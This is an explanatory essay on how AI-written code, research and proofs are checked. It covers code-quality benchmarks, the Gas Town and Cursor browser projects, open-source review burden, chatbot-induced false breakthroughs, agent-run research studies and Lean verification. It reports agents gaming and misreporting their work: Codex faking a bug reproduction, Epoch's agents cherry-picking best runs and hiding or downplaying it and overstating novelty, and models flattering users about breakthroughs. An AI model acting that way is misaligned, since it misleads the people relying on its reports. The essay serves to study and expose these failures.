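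The study offers stronger evidence that debt builds up than that debt ends the speed-up. Debt grew more in projects where Cursor users wrote most of the code, which makes it more likely that Cursor caused the increase. But most of these projects were small, with a median of three contributors. Larger teams may review code more strictly or keep using a tool that individuals would have dropped. The study covers agents from 2024 and the first half of 2025. Many of the projects without Cursor were probably using other AI tools, so the study measures what Cursor added to ordinary practice at that time.

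### Agents that build on their own code

A field study can't show how much of the debt came from the agent and how much from the people directing it. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests agents without people directing them. It has 36 programming problems, each split into three to eight checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent gets a new requirement and has to extend the program it has already written. It has no memory of earlier conversations, so the code is its only record of past work, and it never sees the tests.

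In one problem, the agent builds a tool for searching source code. The tool handles only Python at first, but later it has to handle JavaScript and C++, then more complex search patterns, then automatic fixes, and finally three more languages. An agent that writes rules for Python throughout the program will have to rewrite much of it, whereas one that keeps the language-specific parts separate can add to them. The first set of tests does not distinguish between the two designs.

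Orlanski and colleagues measured the quality of the code in two ways. Verbosity is the share of lines that are either duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in overly complex functions. To calculate it, they give each function a mass:

mass = complexity × √(number of lines)

Complexity here means the number of independent paths through a function, and every "if" and every loop adds to it. Erosion is the share of the total mass of functions that comes from those with a complexity above 10.

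Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 9 and 36 lines, and four small ones with a complexity of 3 and 16 lines each. The large function has a mass of 9 × 6 = 54, and the small ones have 3 × 4 = 12 each. No function has a complexity above 10, so erosion is zero. The agent then adds a feature by adding conditions to the large function, which grows to 64 lines with a complexity of 16. Its mass is now 16 × 8 = 128, and erosion is 128 ÷ (128 + 48), or 73%. If the agent had put the feature in a new function with a complexity of 8, erosion would still be zero.

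The example also shows a weakness of the erosion measure, which can change a lot when a single function in a small program crosses the threshold.

Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models, and none passed every test in any problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of checkpoints. This standard is strict because each checkpoint repeats the tests from earlier ones, so one early mistake can make a model fail every later checkpoint. GPT-5.5 passed the tests of the main features at 67% of checkpoints.

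Erosion increased in 77% of the runs, and verbosity in 75.5%. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded a program's main function from 38 to 240 lines over eight checkpoints. The model wrote near-identical blocks of code to handle seven options and never moved the repeated part into a separate function.

For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 open-source Python projects, from hobby programs to major frameworks:

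| | Agents | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Share in which erosion rose over time | 77% | 53% |

Erosion also grew about five times as fast between checkpoints in the agents' programs as between sampled commits in the human projects. That ratio is less informative than the averages, because a new feature can change a large part of a small program, while the same amount of bad code hardly affects the percentages in a project with a million lines. The human projects are also ones that people kept and published, while the agents' programs include every attempt.

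### Asking for better code

Orlanski and colleagues told the agents in the main experiment only to solve the problem. They then gave three OpenAI models a prompt that listed bad habits to avoid, such as needless complexity. Average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21 for GPT-5.5 and from 0.51 to 0.28 for GPT-5.4. Quality still generally declined from one checkpoint to the next at about the same rate as before, although GPT-5.4's code improved over time.

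The lower starting level deserves more weight than the paper gives it. With the prompt, both models had less erosion than the average human project, and GPT-5.5's verbosity of 0.21 was close to the human figure of 0.19. If erosion kept rising by 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint, the average rate the paper reports, GPT-5.5 would take about ten more checkpoints to reach the human average. That rise might not matter in a short project, but it would in a program that grows for years.

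With the prompt, GPT-5.5 wrote cleaner code, but the share of checkpoints at which it passed every test fell from 14.8% to 9.2%, and each checkpoint cost 11% more. A user who checks only whether the program works would think the prompt was a mistake.

OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models than those in this experiment. Among the models tested, newer ones did not always write cleaner code. Opus 4.7 had slightly more erosion than Opus 4.5 (0.76 versus 0.70), while erosion in OpenAI's models fell from 0.73 for GPT-5.2 Codex to 0.49 for GPT-5.5. The rise in FrontierCode scores since June suggests that current agents write better individual patches, but that benchmark does not require an agent to build on its own earlier code.

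### Security flaws

Ordinary tests are especially poor at finding security flaws. They usually check that a program does what it should, and a security flaw is often something extra that the program allows. For example, tests can confirm that the right password opens an account, but they won't reveal that a specially written web address opens it without a password unless someone thought to try such an address.

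The evidence on the security of agents' code is weaker than the evidence on its complexity. The 30% rise in warnings that He and colleagues measured includes security warnings, but they did not report those separately, and many warnings are false alarms. In their review of earlier research, they note that language models can produce code with security flaws, but that experiments have had mixed results on whether programmers who use a model write more or less secure code. Much of that research tested tools that completed a few lines or answered questions in a chat. An agent may change dozens of files at once, and the person supervising it is less likely to read them all, so the earlier results, whether favorable or not, may not apply to agents.

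FrontierCode 2.0 includes security fixes among its tasks, and it checks whether an agent repairs every instance of a bug when the request mentions only one. A partial repair of an ordinary bug still helps some users, but an attacker may need only one instance of a security flaw that the agent missed.

Human review misses such flaws too. While Cognition was checking its tasks, an agent found a vulnerability in the original project's version of a change. Cognition's staff confirmed it and reported it to the project's maintainers.

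## What happens when projects built by agents meet outsiders?

In a study or a benchmark, someone has agreed in advance to judge an agent's work, but a project that one person builds with agents usually isn't judged independently until after its maker announces it. Two large projects of this kind went public in January 2026, and strangers began criticizing them in detail within days.

### Gas Town and Beads

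Steve Yegge, a programmer known for his essays and his years at Google and Amazon, released Gas Town on New Year's Day. It runs dozens of coding agents at once, each with a fixed role. The user talks to the Mayor, an agent that splits requests into tasks. Agents called Polecats complete one task each and then shut down, the Witness prods any Polecat that gets stuck, and the Refinery merges the finished work. Agents work badly once a conversation gets too long, so Gas Town stores the tasks outside the conversation in Beads, an earlier program of Yegge's, where a new agent can look up its task and continue.

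Appleton, in *Gas Town’s Agent Patterns, Design Bottlenecks, and Vibecoding at Scale*, quotes Yegge's figures of 75,000 lines of code and 2,000 commits in 17 days for Gas Town. Ronacher put Beads at 240,000 lines, which he found absurd for what is basically an issue tracker. Yegge had not read any of Gas Town's code and said he never cared to. He was frank about its condition and warned readers several times not to use it. He was bolder about working with agents in general. *Steve’s Press*, his page of press coverage, quotes him telling the *New York Times Magazine* in March that programmers like him were 10 to 20, or even 100, times as productive as he had ever been.

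Outsiders were less impressed. Ronacher pointed to reports that Gas Town was slow partly because it started seven processes to check which version of Beads was installed. Its diagnostic command timed out, and Beads was almost impossible to uninstall. Appleton had used Gas Town only lightly, but friends who had used it more said it suited only Yegge's way of thinking. Work got lost, and agents fixed the same bug several times. Appleton blamed the design, because Yegge hadn't first decided what the system should be and had kept adding parts until it ran.

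Appleton also defended Gas Town as design fiction, an object from a plausible near future built to provoke questions. Many people had talked about running agents on this scale, but Yegge had tried it. Appleton expected other tools to adopt some of Yegge's ideas, such as fixed roles and tasks stored outside the conversation.

Yegge defended Beads' more than 100 subcommands in a passage that Willison quoted in January, saying that this complexity "isn't for humans; it's for agents". He had watched which commands agents wrongly assumed to exist and added them until nearly every guess worked. This does test whether agents can operate Beads, since a guessed command either works or fails, but not whether anyone benefits from having it.

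By May, Yegge had moved his work to Gas City, a rewrite of Gas Town by Julian Knutsen and Chris Sells, according to his note on *Welcome to Gas City* (Yegge, 2026). In August, in *The Shape of Things to Come* (Yegge, 2026), he wrote that he had only ever used Gas Town "to build itself" and that it had "effectively burned down". He mainly blamed Claude Opus 4.7, which he said always tried to adjust Gas Town before starting any real work. With earlier models, he said, it had worked brilliantly. But if he used Gas Town only to build itself, that praise can only describe how well it built more of Gas Town. Yegge's own account makes Gas Town one of the purest publicly described cases of decoupled work.

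Yegge now runs more agents than before, using a private program called Wheelhouse, and works full time on Wyvern, an online game he launched in 2001 that still has paying players. He says that Claude Fable 5 has completed more than half of an enormous backlog for the game, but that players immediately reject art and storylines made by AI. Gas Town had no audience like that. In November, Software Engineering Daily's *Steve Yegge on Building Software Factories* (2026) still listed failures among his topics, including agents that hamper themselves with rigid rules.

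Yegge still recommends Beads. Gas Town Hall, the community's page on GitHub, lists about 26,600 stars for Beads and 17,800 for Gas Town, but stars are poor evidence of use. Yegge also reports that Knutsen and Sells use Gas City to help run their business. That is better evidence that part of the design is useful, but they aren't really outsiders because they built Gas City.

### Cursor's browser

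In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, published by Cursor on 14 January, the engineer Wilson Lin describes the company's experiments with hundreds of agents working on one codebase. Planning agents created tasks, worker agents carried them out, and a judge agent decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. Lin had the system build a web browser from scratch. It ran for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of code in 1,000 files. Other counts are higher. Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, gives about 1.6 million lines, and Software Improvement Group, a firm that assesses code quality, gives more than 3 million.

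Lin wrote that new agents could still understand the code and make "meaningful progress", and included a short video of the browser. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, announced that the browser "kind of works". *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that his post drew more than 6 million views.

Two days later, a programmer who writes as embedding-shapes tried to compile the browser, but the attempt failed with 34 errors. *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) also reports that the project's automated checks were failing and that none of the last 100 commits compiled cleanly. Cursor had not named any version that worked, so nobody could reproduce its screenshots. embedding-shapes proposed that anything claimed to be a browser should at least compile and display a trivial page.

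In an interview with Willison (2026), *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, Lin said that Cursor never meant the browser, FastRender, for real use. It was a test of how to coordinate agents, and about 2,000 ran at once at the peak. Requiring every commit to compile would often have made the agents wait for one another, so Lin let them introduce small errors, which they usually fixed a few commits later. He said the errors did not pile up. In a demonstration, Wikipedia, CNN and a GitHub page loaded and were usable, though slow. JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive, did not work because an agent had switched it off while others were still building support for it.

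Lin and his critic could both be right. If agents keep introducing new errors while fixing old ones, the code may almost always contain a few errors, so hardly any commit would compile even though each error is soon fixed. The 100 commits were also a small sample of the project's nearly 30,000. If agents made all of those during the week-long run, they averaged about 180 an hour, and 100 commits would cover little more than half an hour. embedding-shapes therefore went too far in suggesting that the browser had never compiled. But Lin's explanation does not address the complaint that Cursor announced a browser without giving outsiders a version they could run. Cursor could have chosen and labelled a working version with very little effort.

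"From scratch" was also an overstatement. The agents had used existing code to lay out pages and had imported a ready-made JavaScript engine while other agents were still writing one. Lin said he had never told them how much to build themselves.

FastRender still had better checks than Gas Town. Lin gave the agents the official web standards, and at an earlier stage they compared screenshots of their pages with reference images. The agents had not written the standards or the images, and either could show that a page was wrong.

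embedding-shapes then built a browser too, by directing a single agent for three days. It has 20,000 lines, about an eightieth of Willison's figure for FastRender, and Willison downloaded it and found it really impressive. The two projects differ in scope, since the smaller browser handles only the text, layout and styling of pages, so their sizes are not directly comparable. But the person directing that one agent had publicly said what a browser must be able to do, and would have looked foolish if it had not compiled.

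Lin's account of the week-long run also covered two projects that attracted much less attention. In one, an agent made video rendering 25 times faster in an upcoming Cursor product, and Cursor merged the code and planned to release it soon. In the other, agents spent over three weeks moving Cursor's own codebase from one web framework to another. That change passed early automated checks but still needed careful human review. The video project is better evidence than the browser of what agents can do for a company, because anyone can time the rendering and Cursor was willing to ship the code to customers.

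### When everyone nearby is already convinced

Yegge had thousands of readers and a busy chat server, but a community can make someone feel that outsiders approve of their work while testing very little of it.

The names in Gas Town may have contributed to this. In *How to think about Gas Town*, Klabnik argues that Yegge chose them deliberately. A well-known programmer who wants like-minded company and doesn't want to explain things to everyone else can drive the rest away by being strange, as the Surrealists did. If this works, it also distorts the feedback. Suppose 1,000 people try a tool, and 900 dislike it and give up within an hour. The feedback in the chat then comes only from the 100 who liked the tool and stayed to talk about it.

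Those who stay can then reward one another. Gas Town Hall has a leaderboard that ranks users' setups by score and by "trust tier", from Drifter to Imperator. Someone unconnected with Yegge also launched a cryptocurrency named after Gas Town, which speculators could profit from whether or not the software worked. Appleton reports that Yegge earned $75,000 from its transaction fees.

Documentation can add to the false reassurance. Ronacher noticed that people who had lost track of what their agents had built would ask agents to document it, and he found the documentation as poor as the code. Later agents may rely on that documentation. For example, if it wrongly describes one part of a program as checking passwords, an agent may build a login page that depends on that part and describe the page as secure. Both descriptions then agree, but nobody has looked at the code that is supposed to check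 passwords.

Some of the harshest criticism of Gas Town appeared on personal blogs and the discussion site Hacker News. Neither Klabnik nor Appleton had used it for serious work, so enthusiasts had a fair reason to discount what they wrote.

These are individuals' observations, and some of them are evidence against the claim that such groups mislead their members. Ronacher took several of his examples from Gas Town's own issue tracker, so people had been reporting faults where its makers would see them. Odd names and in-jokes are also common in software that works well. To show that the groups do mislead their members, researchers would have to compare how well members expect their programs to work for strangers with how well the programs actually work, then make the same comparison for programmers outside the group. Ronacher offers no data of this kind. The closest experimental evidence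 comes from Skitka's flight simulations, in which a second crew member did not reduce the errors that came from trusting a faulty aid, but those crews were pairs of students, so the result may not apply to a community of thousands.

### Gains and costs that fall on different people

Companies can lose the same feedback without any special vocabulary. In June 2026, Charity Majors of the software company Honeycomb published *AI enthusiasts are in a race against time* (Majors, 2026). She illustrates her argument with a conference speaker who is a composite of several real ones, so the story can't count as a case. The speaker told a delighted audience how he had used vibe coding to clear backlogs and finish year-long rewrites in weeks. People Majors knew at his company called the same projects a horror show, and some teams were still cleaning up months later.

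Majors argues that both sides see a real threat. Companies that ignore AI may lose to competitors that use it well, while companies that release code faster than anyone can read it may end up with systems that nobody understands. Neither side learns much from the other because the benefits and the problems fall on different people. For example, an engineer finishes an abandoned migration over a weekend and announces the success at a company meeting. When the migration breaks at night, the colleague who has to get up sees only the failure and complains in private messages. The engineer may not have known what happened after he moved on.

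Aaron Levie makes a similar complaint about chief executives who mistake a prototype for a product. *Sweeping Silicon Valley layoffs are proof that tech CEOs are suffering from ‘AI psychosis’* (Angelo, 2026) reports Levie's example of someone who proudly generates a contract but does not verify its terms before it goes to the other party.

Majors wants people to report costs in the same place as gains. Someone announcing a big success should ask other teams whether it made work for them, and someone doing the cleanup should say so where the success was announced, without sneering. She also wants teams to stop arguing about whether to release code that nobody has read, and to ask the doubters what would make them comfortable with it. The answer might be better tests, a way to switch off a new feature quickly, or a trial on something unimportant, and the team can schedule that work. She thinks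 that the engineers who will support the code should help set the conditions for releasing it, but that they need to know the new tools well if they want others to listen. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, poses her question about unread code more modestly, asking what would let a team spend less effort on review.

Her model is the software company Fin, formerly called Intercom. Its technology chief challenged staff to double their output in a year, and by the company's own count of merged pull requests per person, they tripled it in nine months. He admits that this is an imperfect measure. The other gains are more persuasive because customers would notice them. Downtime fell by 35%, and the backlog of product defects shrank by more than half. Code quality, however, had declined for 18 months, and signs that it was starting to improve were still provisional.

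Fin had unusually disciplined engineers and over a decade of experience with AI, and Majors picked it because it had done so well. It shows what a strong company can achieve, but its figures don't isolate the effect of AI from everything else that changed. One reader objected beneath her essay that sceptics have to accept work they consider bad, while enthusiasts only have to accept limits. Another argued that better tests won't reassure engineers who think success will eliminate their jobs. Majors's remedies work only if people can safely report drawbacks, and she acknowledges that this is harder when the person announcing the success has power over them.

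### Fast repair in place of prevention

Mitchell Hashimoto, co-founder of the infrastructure software company HashiCorp, warned in May 2026 about firms that rely on repairing failures quickly instead of preventing them. Agents make this approach tempting because they can often write a fix within minutes.

A standard formula shows both the appeal and the risk:

share of time a service works = time between failures ÷ (time between failures + repair time).

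Suppose one company's service fails once a month and takes two hours to repair, while another's fails 60 times a month and takes two minutes each time. Both are down for two hours a month, so by this measure they are about equally reliable. Suppose also that one failure in a hundred destroys or leaks customers' data. The first company has a 1% chance of this happening each month, and the second has a chance of 1 − 0.99^60, or about 45%. Repairing failures faster doesn't reduce that risk, because the damage happens before the repair starts.

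Lin's tolerance of broken commits was the same policy, but it did little harm because nobody depended on the browser. Yegge had defended this kind of choice in April, writing in *Welcome to Gas City* that reliability is "a dial" and that you choose where to set it. He is right that a prototype doesn't need to be as reliable as a bank. But when a service has customers, they are the ones who lose data if the company chooses low reliability.

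Luu's *Agentic coding notes from Galapogos Island* offers a stronger counterargument, though it was not a reply to Hashimoto. Luu has seen a team that did no code review but tested very heavily, and says its software was of much higher quality than any he has seen from teams that relied on review. If so, a company can stop reading its code and still prevent failures. Fin's lower downtime also suggests that a company can release much more code without becoming less reliable. But Hashimoto was warning against relying on fast repair alone, and neither example shows that fast repair alone is enough.

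Luu also describes how a test can mislead. In 2025, he asked OpenAI's agent Codex to find the commit that had introduced a bug. After several wrong answers, Codex named a plausible commit and produced a video of the feature working before it and failing after it. Luu was suspicious and tried to reproduce the bug by hand. He found that Codex had built an artificial browser environment that faked the failure, so the video was not the external check it appeared to be.

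### A minute to write, an hour to review

A company can at least pay its staff to fix problems caused by agents, but many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and strangers' agents create work for them. Ronacher complained that more pull requests arrived every day that took someone a minute to generate and would take an hour to review.

Suppose a project receives 30 of these submissions a day, which took the 30 contributors half an hour in total. Reviewing them takes 30 hours, but the project's volunteers have two hours a day between them, so the backlog grows by 28 hours a day. To keep up, they would have to deal with each submission in four minutes. Ronacher says he needs minutes just to work out whether someone prompted an agent carelessly, so sorting the submissions could take up all the time available for reviewing them.

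Before agents, the effort of writing a change deterred many weak submissions. Suppose a contributor considers a merged pull request worth ten hours of effort, perhaps because it looks good to employers. If the change takes five hours to write, submitting it makes sense only if the chance of acceptance is at least one in two. If it takes a minute, a chance of one in 600 is enough. A contributor who reasons this way will submit many more changes, and maintainers will have to review ones that nobody would have written before.

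*Recently* (MacWright, 2026) describes a project where this seems to be happening. Tom MacWright maintains Simple Statistics, a free library of statistical functions, and on 1 December he reported that it was receiving a record number of pull requests each month. Almost none were written by hand, and none came from the library's users. Use of the library was also growing, but he saw no connection between that growth and the pull requests.

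The changes were technically valid, but they dealt with rare cases that no user would reach or with behaviour that users might consider normal. Merging some of them made a library that MacWright had deliberately named "Simple" less simple. He could not see why people had their agents work on his projects, but he suspected that many wanted to make their GitHub profiles look better. Tests would not have helped him, because the code worked. The contributors had never needed the changes themselves, so they had no way of knowing whether anyone else did.

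### How projects have responded

MacWright now requires that a human be involved in each contribution, that people write by hand, and that they find the problems themselves. The last condition is easy to meet for someone who has run into a bug while using the library, but it excludes anyone who has only told an agent to look for something to improve.

Other projects have changed the incentives or restricted who may contribute. In January 2026 Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the widely used data-transfer program curl, ended its payments for reports of security flaws. He wanted to remove the incentive for sending badly researched reports, whether or not AI had written them. Hashimoto released a tool called Vouch, which lets maintainers refuse a newcomer's contributions until someone they trust has vouched for that person. The drawing-software company tldraw announced that it would automatically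 close pull requests from outsiders.

According to Ronacher, some projects ask contributors for the prompt they gave their agent, either along with the code or in place of it. A prompt is often much shorter than the code and shows what the contributor wanted. Maintainers may also trust an agent more when they run it themselves. But they have to pay for the run and check the result, so asking for prompts saves them time only if they can reject most ideas after reading the prompt.

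All these rules can turn away good contributors. MacWright finds it odd to reject valid changes that he would once have been excited to receive. A vouching rule is hardest on capable people who don't yet know anyone in the project, and a rule that contributions be written by hand also excludes people who use agents carefully.

Nobody knows yet how large this loss is. A fall in submissions would not show its size, because both good and bad submissions may have stopped, and maintainers rarely hear from people who read the rules and left. MacWright's rules are also too new to have shown much effect.

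Strict rules could even help good newcomers. Suppose 3 of a project's 30 daily submissions are good and the volunteers have time to review 2, which they pick at random. They will find a good one about once every five days. Now suppose a strict rule cuts the total to 4 a day and drives away 2 of the 3 good contributors. The volunteers still review 2 a day but now find a good one about every other day. The project receives two-thirds fewer good submissions but accepts more than twice as many of them as before. This works only if the volunteers were overwhelmed before the rule. A project that could already review everything would simply lose the two contributors, either of whom might have become a maintainer later.

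Some of the loss won't appear in counts of pull requests. MacWright has been writing a drawing tool called Pathfind by hand, for fun. He might make it open source one day but hasn't yet, partly because he doesn't want to deal with pull requests from language models.

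## How do AI-assisted science and mathematics get checked?

Scientists also receive work that strangers produced with a model. Some of it comes from people who sincerely believe they have made a great discovery, as Allan Brooks did after long conversations with a chatbot. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real* (eggsyntax, 2025), a guide for such people posted on the discussion forum LessWrong in September 2025, warns that models have led many more people to a false belief of this kind than to a real breakthrough.

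The post lists signs that a model may have misled a reader about a breakthrough. One is that the model confirmed the breakthrough late in a long conversation or with its memory of the user switched on. Others are that the reader has never published peer-reviewed research in the field, which is often physics, mathematics, AI, consciousness or a mixture of these, and that the theory uses words such as "recursive", "quantum" and "emergent". The model may also have told the reader that their scepticism shows the breakthrough is valid, so the reader ends up with support for the theory whether they doubt it or not.

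### Checking a breakthrough

These signs describe the person and the conversation, so they can't show that the theory is wrong. eggsyntax treats them as a reason to check it in three steps:

1. Give a written summary to a leading model that has never discussed the idea, using a new account or with memory switched off. The suggested prompt asks whether the work is valid and new, and whether the mathematics is correct. It doesn't reveal who wrote the summary, because models often flatter people about their own work.
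2. Turn the idea into a specific, quantitative hypothesis. Register in public what it predicts and how you will analyse the results, then run an experiment that would expose the hypothesis if it were false.
3. Write the shortest and clearest version you can, link to the data and to the model's evaluation, and politely ask scientists for feedback.

Before the first step, users should decide how much weight to give the new model's answer. They should also avoid taking a critical answer back to the first model, because it will probably convince them the criticism is wrong.

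Users also need to decide in advance how many models they will ask, because an approval is weaker evidence if they keep asking until they get one. Suppose one claimed breakthrough in a thousand is real, and a fresh model approves 90% of the real ones and 10% of the false ones. One approval then raises the chance that an idea is real from 0.1% to about 0.9%. If the user instead asks up to five new models, stopping when one approves, and the models' errors are independent, 41% of false ideas will win an approval. An approval then raises the chance that an idea is real to only about 0.24%.

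One reader tried the prompt on what they called a "crank-flavored" essay about ageing. Gemini 2.5 Pro praised it as masterful. Claude Opus 4.1 gave it 2 out of 10 for novelty because biologists had studied the idea for decades. Both models correctly reported that the essay contained no new discovery, but an author hoping for praise could have found plenty in Gemini's answer. eggsyntax planned to stop recommending Gemini for this purpose. All these models are now out of date.

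### What readers objected to

In the comments, Charlie Steiner called the second step the weakest part of the post, because science is not a fixed procedure. Scientists also build instruments, look for patterns in data without a hypothesis, and find simpler theories that make the same predictions as the accepted ones. Steiner worried that the intended readers would see the requirements as a way to shut them out. He would instead ask whether they know the current state of the field and have done the hard work that would make their idea useful to other scientists.

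eggsyntax agreed with most of this but kept the requirements, expecting that readers whom a model had fooled would seize on any exception. Many of the theories eggsyntax had read could not produce a prediction at all, because their terms were too vague. Some added together quantities in different units.

Another reader thought people should engage with a model's criticisms instead of deciding beforehand how much they count. eggsyntax replied that people in this situation have already had plenty of feedback on details but no judgement of the whole, and that unless they commit beforehand, they can easily dismiss an answer they don't like.

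A later commenter had been deep in a project that matched the post's list of signs, and felt "crushed and humiliated" on reading it. The commenter contacted experts, got no reply, and finally decided to prepare a paper for peer review, reasoning that reviewers would have to evaluate it in good faith. The commenter did not blame the post but thought that some people with sensible ideas would give up. eggsyntax finds the thought of discouraging a future Feynman horrifying, but says that fresh models still tend to give projects the benefit of the doubt.

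Steiner is right about how science works, but professionals who skip the formal steps usually have colleagues who will criticize their ideas anyway. Someone working alone with a chatbot does not, so an experiment may be the only check available. Nobody has counted how many sound ideas such advice discourages, or how many people it saves from wasting a year.

### Agents that review their own research

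Professional researchers can also hand a whole project to an agent, and then someone has to judge the result. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from a model's training data. An agent received each paper's central question, but not its methods or findings. It had six days, $3,000 to spend on Claude Opus 4.8, and computing time for experiments. Researchers who had worked on the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

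The graders rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and the graders found a few minor results interesting. But one agent had tried a handful of signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal existed. Viet Nguyen, one of the graders, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

Each agent could send its finished paper to a subagent, a second copy of the model that saw only the paper and reviewed it as a referee would. In about fifteen rounds of revision, this reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that human graders later made. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, but they rarely reconsidered the data or the method, partly because the reviews listed fatal flaws alongside trivial ones and the agents gave them similar weight. When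 one outside reviewing tool was more lenient, both agents cited its approval in their final reports.

They also had time and money to start again. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, and one settled on a method after five of its 42 planned hours of exploration. The plugin that grew for six weeks had an internal check that was too lenient, but here the work continued in the same direction despite a harsh one. A critical review helps only if the agent, or a person watching it, is willing to abandon the work in response.

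Kirgis and colleagues note that the AI reviewers may not be good judges of quality. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. The human graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two papers are a very small sample, although a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways.

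### When an agent reports its own results

The research group Epoch AI gave agents a similar problem with a score attached. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe asking Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a new way to train a language model after its initial training. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Epoch compared their results with those of SDPO, a method published too recently to be in either model's training data.

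Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading. The figure fell to 15% after Epoch adjusted for the method's slower training and excluded gains that came from luck. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

The models' write-ups made their work look better than it was. When the models stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that this was "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model being trained). It mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own.

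Reporting only the best of several runs can make a useless method look good. Suppose a method has no effect, and chance moves each run's score up or down by about one point (a standard deviation of 1). The average change over ten runs will be close to zero, but the best run will show a gain of about 1.5 points on average. A reader who sees only the best score can't tell this from a real improvement of 1.5 points.

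Both write-ups also exaggerated how new the methods were, although the models' reasoning showed that they had built on existing work. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably been trained on the SDPO paper. Neither fully solved the task, but Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without crediting it.

Kirgis and colleagues, by contrast, found no sign that their agents had hidden or misrepresented results. The agents gave up their more marketable claims when experiments did not support those claims. The tasks may explain the difference between the studies, since an agent can raise a score by luck more easily than it can satisfy a referee. In both studies, experts still had to check the work in detail. Owen and Bye conclude that this need reduces the value of using AI for research.

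### What a proof checker verifies

eggsyntax exempts pure mathematics from the second step and tells mathematicians to look for feedback elsewhere. Many now get it from Lean, a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs so precisely that a computer can check them. The core of Lean, called the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions, from earlier theorems and from a few basic assumptions called axioms. It doesn't matter how persuasive the proof is, or whether a person or a model wrote it.

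A proof checker lets a reviewer read only the statement of the theorem, which may be a few lines long, while the computer checks the argument. Without one, somebody has to follow the whole argument, which can take weeks.

Those lines can still be wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, according to which aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when *n* is 3 or more. Buzzard's version looks right but uses Lean's natural numbers, which include zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false. Lean will process it without an error but reject any attempt to prove it.

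A statement that is true but too weak can do more damage. Suppose someone states Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean only for exponents divisible by 4. Fermat himself found an argument for that case, so Lean would accept a proof of it. But anyone who read only "checked in Lean" would think the code proved the whole theorem.

Lean's manual, in a section that Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* devotes to this problem, recommends stricter checks when there is more reason for suspicion:

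| Check | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Lean accepts the theorem | The proof itself has no gaps |
| List the axioms behind the theorem | The earlier results it uses have no gaps, and nobody has added an assumption |
| Replay the stored proof with a tool called lean4checker | Protection against some bugs, and against code that slips in unchecked theorems |
| Run a tool called comparator, with a second, independently written checker | Protection against deliberate deception and against a bug in one of the checkers |

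The second check is needed because Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing proof. A theorem can look finished while depending on another that contains a "sorry". For the last check, a person writes the theorem's statement separately, and the tool confirms that the submitted proof proves that exact statement. The manual groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones, since a model trying to get a proof accepted may find a loophole that an honest mathematician wouldn't look for.

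Lean has had a bug that affected whether its results could be trusted, which is one reason to use a second checker. But none of these checks can show that the statement expresses what its writer meant.

### When the statement is thousands of lines long

The statement of Fermat's theorem is easy to read because everyone knows what a whole number is. Reading a statement is much harder when it involves objects that Lean's main library, Mathlib, doesn't define yet. Buzzard describes a statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, that depends on more than 10,000 lines of new definitions.

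The company Axiom used AI to write a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups. This theorem lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. The theorem's meaning in Lean depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Some of these define the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list, and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked those definitions carefully.

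He writes that the best evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's system managed to prove it. If the code defined one of the groups incorrectly, the real group would be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false and impossible to prove. But this reasoning doesn't cover every mistake, because a definition loose enough to let in extra groups would make the theorem easier to prove.

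Running the check can also be difficult. When Anthropic produced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, it asked Buzzard to examine the 13 million lines of code. His computer ran out of memory. He told Anthropic he could say nothing about the proof until he had seen the code compile. The company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled on it.

In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues are optimistic about AI but worry about calls to put all of mathematics into Lean as fast as possible. They write that doing this badly is more likely to cause lasting damage than merely to waste resources. This could happen, for example, if an unchecked definition entered a library and hundreds of later proofs imported it. Lean would accept those proofs even if the definition were wrong, much as agents can rely on a mistaken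 description in a project's documentation.

These difficulties are smaller for mathematicians checking their own work. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) uses AI and Lean to verify his own papers, and gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading model can follow. Two years ago, few mathematicians could have done this alone. An author already knows the intended theorem and can compare the Lean statement with it. A model can do the tedious work of writing the proof in Lean, and Lean's kernel will reject the proof if it's wrong.

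### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

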